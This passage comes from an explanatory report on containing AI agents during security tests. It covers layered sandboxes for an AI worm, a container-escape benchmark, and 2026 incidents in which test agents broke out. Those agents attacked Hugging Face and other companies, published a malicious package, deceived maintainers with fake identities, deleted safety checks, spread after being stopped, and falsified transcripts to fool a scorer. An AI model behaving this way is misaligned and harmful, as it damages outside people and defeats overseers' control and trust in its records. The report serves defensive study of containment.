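Agents that write or repair software need packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers download. Researchers can copy a whole collection of packages onto a local server, called a mirror. They can also use a caching proxy, a go-between that keeps copies of whatever it has fetched. An ordinary caching proxy fetches anything it lacks from the internet, so it leaves a path out of the experiment. It is much safer if researchers fill it with the needed packages before the run and then disconnect it from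 the internet.

#### Separating runs

Experiments usually involve many runs, often at the same time. If two runs share a machine or a network, an agent in one can change the results of the other, or leave behind a password that makes the next attack easier. Researchers avoid this by giving each run its own virtual network and starting it from a clean copy of the same machines. Deleting the machines after a run is more reliable than cleaning them, because an agent with full control of a machine may have left something researchers don't know to look for.

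### A self-spreading agent behind four layers

For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues needed almost every part of their attack to work. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms carry a fixed set of exploits, but this one uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it reaches. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the worm doesn't depend on an AI company that could cut it off.

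The researchers built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one planted weakness of a kind found in real companies. They released the worm on one attacking machine and let it run for seven days without intervening. Over 15 runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. The researchers left out features that would have helped it hide, but it could still have spread to real machines with similar weaknesses.

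The worm tries to gain complete control of every machine it enters. If it succeeds, it also controls any firewall or off switch on that machine. Guan and colleagues therefore required that whatever enforces the containment run with privileges the agent can't obtain. In their laboratory, the operating system on which the hypervisor runs and separate supporting servers enforced the containment.

#### The four layers

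A firewall on the hypervisor's host drops all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule allows it. Machines in the same copy of the company network can reach one another. Web requests can leave, but the host redirects them to a proxy. The virtual machines can also reach five services on the host: address lookup, a clock, data collection, a relay for questions to the language model, and a service that issues launch permits.

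The proxy makes the internet seem available. Before the experiment, the researchers stored the packages that the worm would need to install itself. The proxy supplies those packages and returns an ordinary error for anything else. The only sign of the proxy inside the virtual machines is a certificate that lets it read encrypted requests.

The laboratory's own servers could still send traffic outside the experiment. The proxy might contact a real website to check its certificate, or the address service might forward a query to an outside server. The researchers therefore add another layer that blocks the servers' own outgoing connections, and they switch it on before launching the agent.

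The remaining layer guards against a researcher's mistake, such as starting the worm on a laptop outside the laboratory. The agent must get a permit before it runs, and the permit service refuses any request that comes from outside the virtual network or is made when an automatic check finds that a containment rule is missing. Guan and colleagues call this a safety mechanism, not a security boundary, because anyone with the source code can delete the permit request.

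The firewall alone contains most kinds of traffic. It lets web traffic through by design, so the proxy and the block behind it have to contain that traffic. The most likely failure is an administrator accidentally deleting the rule that sends web requests to the proxy. A watchdog program checks for that rule every 60 seconds and restores it if it is missing.

#### What failed inside the laboratory

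Guan and colleagues report that the worm never got out. But several weaker barriers inside the laboratory did fail, and all of them were within the agent's reach:

- The agent's code contained a list of machines it must not attack, such as those used for monitoring. The agent sometimes found the list and removed the address it wanted. The firewall stopped the resulting attempts.
- Part of the permit check ran inside the agent and wrongly rejected some operating systems. On several occasions, an agent whose new copy had failed to start found the check in the copy's code, deleted it and tried again successfully.
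- The researchers accidentally packed a file of administrators' passwords with the worm. The agent found the passwords and shared them with its other copies, which then spread much faster. The passwords worked only inside the imitation company.
- When the researchers tried to stop that run by hand, they missed one copy, and it spread across the network again. They left the run out of their main results.
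- In two runs, the agent arranged for its copies to restart after someone stopped them, although nobody had asked it to.

The agent's edit to the permit check illustrates why enforcement has to be out of the agent's reach. The agent had no instruction to attack the safeguards. It was trying to get a program to start, and the check blocked it, as a bug would have. A barrier inside the sandbox can therefore fail even if the agent isn't trying to escape.

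An attack can also corrupt the experiment's records, which Singh and colleagues count as a threat to a sandbox alongside harm to outsiders. The worm could rewrite the code that logged its actions, so Guan and colleagues also inspected every machine from outside to confirm which ones it had taken over.

#### The remaining risks

Guan and colleagues identify the hypervisor as the main remaining risk. The most stripped-down hypervisors couldn't run their Windows machines or give a virtual machine access to a physical graphics processor, so the researchers used a standard hypervisor with more simulated devices. They don't claim it is as secure as the large cloud companies' hypervisors.

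Making the experiment more realistic also directly weakened its isolation. In the main runs, the worm's language model ran on shared processors outside the imitation company, because the laboratory had only 30 of them for 15 simultaneous experiments. To test whether the worm could set up the model on a captured machine, the researchers attached real graphics processors to some of the virtual machines. The worm succeeded in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. But a virtual machine with its own graphics processor has more direct access to the hardware, and according to the paper, cloud companies avoid this arrangement for programs they don't trust.

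The researchers had planned this containment with unusual care, but they found a gap in the firewall only when they reviewed it after the experiments. An agent with full control of a virtual machine could have sent messages from a false address to the services on the host. It wouldn't have received the replies, so it couldn't have held an ordinary exchange with those services, and the researchers rate the gap as minor. A different kind of rule closes it.

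The 15 runs show that the layers can hold a busy and inventive agent of modest ability whose targets are all inside the experiment, but not whether they would hold a much stronger model that was trying to escape. The worm used a small model published in 2025, and only 44 per cent of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Nobody had told it to attack the hypervisor, and its skills were in other areas. Guan and colleagues expect more capable models to need more layers, and recommend that independent reviewers examine the containment separately from the science. Such reviews would also have exposed the failure to describe containment that Rossow and colleagues found.

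### A sandbox inside a sandbox

Containment is harder when the sandbox itself is under attack. Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models break out of containers, so a successful run ends with the agent outside its container. The benchmark therefore runs the container inside a virtual machine and stores the flag as a file in the virtual machine, where the agent can reach it only by escaping the container. An agent that escapes is still inside the virtual machine, and Inspect runs on a separate host outside it.

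Each of the benchmark's 18 tasks contains a known weakness in a container's settings, the software that runs containers, or the kernel. The agent is told that it is in a container and must escape, but not which weakness is present. The researchers ran each model five times on each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

GPT-5 escaped in 50 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent. Both did well on the easiest tasks, which mostly involve careless settings like those in hurriedly built software. Each succeeded in 40 per cent of runs on tasks of medium difficulty, and no model solved any of the hardest ones. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

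The results were out of date within about two months of publication, when Marchand and colleagues tested newer models and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. The newer models had a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original, which may explain some of the improvement. In the original tests, success rose steadily with the number of tokens, so a container that holds during a short run may not hold during a long one.

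#### How well the nesting worked

During development, the researchers found four unintended ways to reach the flag. In two of them, the virtual machine still accepted its default login details, so the agent could log in without using the planted weakness. In another, a kernel prepared for one flaw also contained one that was easier to exploit. The researchers removed these shortcuts and read the transcripts of successful escapes to look for others.

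The default logins were a fault in the outer sandbox, which was supposed to have no known weaknesses. They let agents into the virtual machine but not out of it, so they spoiled the measurement without endangering anyone. However, the researchers learned of the logins because agents used them. If a similar fault had let agents out of the virtual machine, the researchers might have learned of it when an agent escaped.

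In the longer runs, agents sometimes crashed the container, or the whole virtual machine, while attempting an exploit. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure, reasoning that it would attract attention in a real company and end the attack. Crashes make the scores harder to interpret, since some of those agents might otherwise have escaped. They are also a reason to keep logs and monitoring outside the virtual machine, so that they survive a crash.

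The study doesn't measure how secure the outer sandbox is, because it excludes attacks on hypervisors. Nesting also doesn't protect other people on the internet, since the agent had outside network access, although it had no search tool. In the Institute's terms, the benchmark has strong host isolation and weak network isolation. Weak network isolation may be acceptable when the agent's goal is to reach a file one layer up, but it would be reckless with the self-spreading worm, which looks for other machines to attack.

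The success rates measure how often a model can find and use a planted weakness in a system with little monitoring, so they don't show how likely the same model is to escape from a carefully configured and fully updated container.

### Weaknesses in the sandboxes themselves

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products that companies use to run code written by AI. They did not plant any weaknesses. Three of the products use microVMs and one uses an ordinary container. The fifth, gVisor, uses a userspace kernel, a substitute that handles most of a program's requests so that few reach the real kernel.

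They tested each product with its default settings on the same computer, using 28 checks for information about the host that was visible from inside. They also counted how many flaws in each product's engine (the underlying software that does the isolating) were published over 24 months.

| Product | Type | Checks that leaked host information | Published flaws in the engine | Of these, possible escapes | Age of the engine version |
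|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | MicroVM | 0 | 2 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
| arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | 2 | 1 | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | 0 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 2 | 3 | 0 | Current |
| daytona | Container | 10 | 4 | 4 | Current |

How much information leaks from the host depends closely on the type of isolation. The container shares the host's kernel, so a program inside it can read the host's processor model and disk serial numbers. The microVMs reveal almost nothing about the host.

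Until 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov believed that Firecracker, the microVM engine behind e2b, had no published flaw that could lead to an escape. Two were published that year, and the engine behind arrakis had one as well. Each of the three gave an attacker a way to affect something outside the virtual machine, but nobody had published a complete attack using the most serious one.

The engine behind microsandbox has no published flaws, but the researchers found no public program of automated testing for it and no academic study of its security, so they treat its security as unmeasured. The flaw counts omit the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws over the same period. A container exposes much more of the host's kernel to attack than the other types do, so the count of four flaws in its engine understates the danger.

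Slow updating was a bigger problem than slow repair. The engines' developers usually published a fix on the same day as the flaw, but the products' makers didn't always adopt it. The makers of arrakis kept an old version of their engine through 12 later releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. The makers of daytona, which has the weakest type of isolation, were up to date, but daytona's settings prevent users from adding five of the seven extra protections the researchers considered unless they change the product's code.

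Automated testing varied just as much. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. Of the five engines, only gVisor had a continuous fuzzing program with public results. The engine behind arrakis had fuzzing tests for the component where its possible escape appeared, but the project's routine checks only confirmed that the tests could be built and never ran them. An outside security researcher found the flaw by hand.

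Andronchik and Lokhmakov rightly decline to combine these measurements into one ranking. No product pairs a microVM with continuous public fuzzing, and a laboratory that picks the strongest type of isolation may still get an engine more than a year old. The choice of product also matters less than how the laboratory runs it, since anyone hosting their own sandbox can install a newer version.

### Why a shared service can undo a strong sandbox

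The comparison leaves out attacks on the systems that manage a sandbox. This keeps the study manageable, but an agent might find those systems easier to attack than the hypervisor.

Suppose the freight company's agent runs in a secure microVM with no internet connection. It needs packages, so the researchers let it send requests to a package server outside the microVM, which can fetch missing packages from the internet. The agent can't contact an outside machine itself, but it can ask the server to do so. If the server fetches from any address it receives, or has a flaw that lets the agent run commands on it, the agent is effectively online. The hypervisor hasn't failed, because it passed only traffic that the researchers had allowed. A package service was the way out at OpenAI in July 2026.

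A service that manages containers is even more dangerous. According to Marchand and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (2024) describes a capture-the-flag test in which the management service on the evaluation host was exposed by mistake. The model found the service and used it to start new containers and read protected files. It did not need to break out of its own container, because the service could create others.

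Even address lookups can carry data out of the experiment. If the lookup service forwards queries it can't answer, an agent can put data in a query that reaches an outside server. This is why Guan and colleagues blocked outgoing traffic from their own servers as well as from the virtual machines. Their lookup service could still answer queries about the imitation company, but it couldn't forward any to the internet.

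A shared service can also connect runs that should be separate. The 15 copies of the imitation company had separate virtual networks, but all of them sent questions to the language model through the same distribution point. Guan and colleagues limited that service to returning the model's text, with no access to files or a command line. A flaw in it would still have put all 15 experiments at risk.

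Researchers can reduce these risks by assuming that the agent may take over any service it can reach. Each service then needs its own restrictions and should have no more outside access than the agent has. The freight company's package server, for example, should hold a fixed collection of packages and have no internet connection. The agent will sometimes request a missing package and get an error that an employee at a real company wouldn't see.

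## How did tests of AI agents reach real systems in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or companies during tests. All the tests were capability evaluations with safeguards off, not control experiments.

OpenAI's agents got online by breaking out of a closed environment. Anthropic's found a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

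### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program to capture a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, every agent ran in its own container with no direct connection to the internet. An agent that needed a software package requested it from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted inside its research environment. Artifactory could contact the internet, so the intended boundary held only as long as agents could not make Artifactory do anything except supply packages.

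Many agents also shared one login to Artifactory, which let them leave files there for one another. They began doing so in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Nobody at OpenAI had planned for agents to use Artifactory as a message board, and they didn't need to exploit any flaw to do it.

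| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs left notes for one another in the package service | – |
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service | – |
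| 27 June | Agents scanned the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the service unavailable | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and blocked the flaw behind it |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8–9 July | Agents started a new message board and reached the internet through a different flaw | – |
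| 10 July | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research machines | An alert led OpenAI to an ExploitGym run |
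| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI connected the two events, stopped ExploitGym and made the incident public |

OpenAI missed two good chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June, responders found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines, but let the run continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the whole service. They removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaw, but left agents with a package service that could connect to the internet. Evaluations resumed two days later, and the agents were online again within about a day. OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not understand how significant the agents' messages were, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

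The other layers of containment had mixed results. Host isolation failed on 9 July, when two agents independently took control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent got out through the package service instead.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They copied four private code repositories, along with credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They had administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on one machine. They also used a stranger's account on another company's storage service and broke into a customer's program on the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

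Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible six days after the attack ended, and only because other agents had begun to attack OpenAI's infrastructure and set off an alert.

Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The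 rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

### Why impossible tasks mattered

According to OpenAI, no model had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

No model had solved 22 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks, though some of those may still have solutions. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. This is more than the unsolved share, so either the estimate is too high or models had earned credit for some impossible tasks by cheating. Cheating is plausible because OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

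An agent with an impossible task can succeed only by doing something its testers didn't intend, and OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up. The tasks concern flaws in existing software, so a stuck agent will often look for another version of the program or for published instructions. In this environment, that search led agents to the package service, and through it to each other. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for much longer than its public products do, to measure their maximum ability. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. Hard tasks keep agents working longer, so the figures can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of a long run.

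The agents could have passed without attacking anyone, because within hours of setting up the July message board they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a second AI model would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by an unintended route. OpenAI had not installed this check, yet the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the check worked.

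OpenAI instead says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Both motives probably played a part, but Wijk and colleagues' explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had the flags. The practical lesson for test designers is that a random flag would have removed the easiest shortcut, and that a task with no legitimate solution can lead an agent to try whatever else it can reach.

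### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar behaviour. It reviewed 141,006 runs and on 30 July disclosed three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company.

The tests were meant to run on a private simulated network with no route to the internet, and Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines did have access, and neither company knew. A model that came across a real company had therefore been told, in effect, that the company was simulated. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

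#### The company with a real namesake

For one exercise, Irregular invented a target company whose name matched a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one on the internet and attacked it. The model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually noted in its reasoning that the system was real. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it did not stop in any of the four.

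#### The missing software package

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package did not exist, and the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the simulated employees to install it.

Publishing the package took Mythos 5 a great deal of effort, all on the real internet. PyPI required an e-mail address, and the first e-mail services the model tried required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free e-mail provider that PyPI accepted. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them.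 One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' genuine security certificates. It also took the date on the systems, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the environment.

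#### The model that stopped

The remaining incident involved an internal research model. It couldn't reach its simulated target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic first presented the model's decision to stop attacking as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better, though it warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. When its researchers later restarted the model from points within the same run, it kept attacking in most of the replays, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

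#### How Anthropic found the incidents, and what it missed

Anthropic started its review on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how often a model will attack outsiders, because the review covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in many of them it may never have come across a real outside system.

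On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. Its original review had missed the incident because the search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged. The company found no further incidents of similar severity.

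SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* gives more detail about the January case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried eight times to abandon the task but had no working way to do so. It then found a third party's machine, gained administrator access, viewed one person's personal information and changed some system settings. The model might not have harmed anyone if it had been able to quit.

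### The AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, which they could use to download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its researchers were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks and defences. They tested seven models over 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems. AISI intended the attacks to stay inside the range but had no technical barrier to keep them there.

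Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The rate was far higher than in Anthropic's review, but every AISI agent had a live connection, so the difference reflects the conditions more than the models.

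Mythos 5 took the most serious actions during one long effort to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run its code. Later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

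On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says some actions had limited real-world effects in contained circumstances. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

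In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior.

The timing is hard to defend because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

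### The cases compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents got online | Escape through a flaw | A door left open by mistake | A door opened on purpose |
| Intended boundary | Containers with packages but no direct internet access | A simulated network with no internet access | A simulated network, plus the internet for downloading tools |
| What failed | A shared package service, then the response to early alerts | The network settings, and checks by both companies | The assumption that agents would use the internet only for tools |
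| What testers told the agents about limits | To use only the specified flaw | That they had no internet access; nothing about which systems were in scope | Nothing that ruled out using the internet or deceiving people |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | Anthropic, when it searched old transcripts | AISI's security monitoring |
| Delay | 12 days from reaching the internet on 8 July to linking the attack to OpenAI | About three months for the April activity; about seven for the January incident | Up to three days |
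| Known harm | Private code, credentials and data taken from Hugging Face; misuse of other companies' services | Break-ins at outside organisations; personal data viewed or copied; records deleted | Attempts to deceive real people; no lasting harm found |

The sandbox held at AISI, so checking only for weaknesses in it would not have revealed the danger there. At Anthropic, a simple test of whether the machines could reach an outside address would probably have revealed the fault. OpenAI's environment would have passed that test, because the route out depended on flaws nobody had yet found.

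Other incidents were also reported that year. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's earlier report of three breaches at three laboratories, all involving one vendor. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, describes OpenAI agents hijacking a German-language wiki and other websites. OpenAI disclosed that incident only after Reuters had made it public. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

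### Alignment or basic security?

People who have studied these incidents disagree about whether the cause was poor security or misalignment. If it was poor security, the testers left open a route that they should have closed, and the remedy is better containment. If it was misalignment, the models did things that their developers wanted them to refuse, and may do them again wherever they can.

In July, Anthropic leaned towards seeing its incidents as a security problem, calling them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic had ordered the models to attack something and told them that they were in a simulation, so on this view they made an understandable mistake. The Next Web similarly blames the evaluation supply chain, because all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in environments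 built by the same partner.

In September, Anthropic said that it should not have relied on what its models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. After further experiments, it diagnosed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when doing so could cause harm.

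#### What the experiments on Mythos 5 found

Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the PyPI incident, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these outputs probably came from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently recognise the internet, but stopped doing so once it had committed to a plan.

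The researchers also restarted the model from points in the original transcript after changing the evidence it saw. When they added signs that the target was real shortly before the model settled on publishing the package, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it continued to act outside the sandbox in around 45 per cent of replays, regardless of the evidence.

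Two more direct interventions worked much better. When the researchers inserted a line stating that a machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. When they reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. If the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40 per cent. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gives it momentum that overrides earlier instructions.

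These experiments weaken the defence that Mythos 5 was simply deceived, but they don't establish that it secretly knew the truth, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it did. The replays also began partway through a long attack, so the model may partly have been continuing a pattern already in the transcript. Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. Hints that it didn't made it attack much less often.

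#### The evidence from OpenAI and AISI

The case for misalignment is stronger at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack anyway. They reasoned that the results would be useful to all of them, and were generally inclined to help their peers.

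OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. Some training tasks had missing or broken tools, and agents that got around the problem by breaking into other parts of their environment sometimes earned a reward, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that such probing had increased as training went on.

OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned but describes the incident as a rare coincidence of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also points out that the evaluation lacked the instructions and controls its products have. In a later test built on ExploitGym, adding the software and standing instructions from one of those products reduced attacks on infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. The experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but if the results are confirmed,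 whether a model tries to break out depends heavily on its operators' instructions.

AISI's researchers can't say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and describe the evidence as mixed. They accept that their own choices made the behaviour possible, but say its extent and severity surprised them.

#### What each explanation accounts for

Misalignment led the agents to act as they did, and poor security let those actions reach outsiders. Anthropic's incidents required both, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented them. The OpenAI case is harder to blame on security alone because the agents created part of the opening themselves. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security controls won't be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

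The security explanation matters more for control experiments, because the researchers tell the model to attack and so can't rely on its good behaviour to contain the experiment. The misalignment evidence also suggests that an agent told to attempt one narrow forbidden act may go beyond it. For example, the freight company's agent is told to steal a single key, but if it can't get that key, it may look for another company's.

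Anthropic later tested its safeguards against the three main incidents. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, as the company had said in July, but a system for blocking dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked only two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the PyPI incident because it relied on Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning that everything was simulated.

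Newer models do better in Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents. In an exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether later models improved because they were trained better or because they are better at recognising tests.

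### What METR's reviews add

Wijk and colleagues conducted an outside review of how OpenAI's agents reasoned and worked together, using the agents' transcripts and messages. They described the scale of the attack, the agents' interest in the scorer, and how much effort the agents put into falsifying their own records. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent managed to make a transcript show a command or result that wasn't genuine.

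All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the two accounts refer to different records. Falsified transcripts would be a serious problem for control experiments, because the monitor would be judging an inaccurate record of the attack.

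The review has substantial limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. They had six days at OpenAI to address seven questions, and they covered events only up to 13 July, before agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The review's scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether there was a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, but the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

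The evidence included more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was far too much for three people to read. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it had.

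METR has since argued for broader investigations. It has recorded 44 cases of agents built by leading AI companies defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations into the worst cases, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved.

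Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week METR review of its four incidents. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. AISI also plans a METR review, but was still deciding its scope when it published its account. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

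## What should be done before, during and after a run?

Laboratories and governments responded to the incidents of 2026 by writing precautions for tests that could reach outsiders. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices on 16 October. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during AI tests. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is also advisory.

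NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It calls these agents "super intelligence" (SI). A recent executive order directs US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so it doesn't imply a new kind of system.

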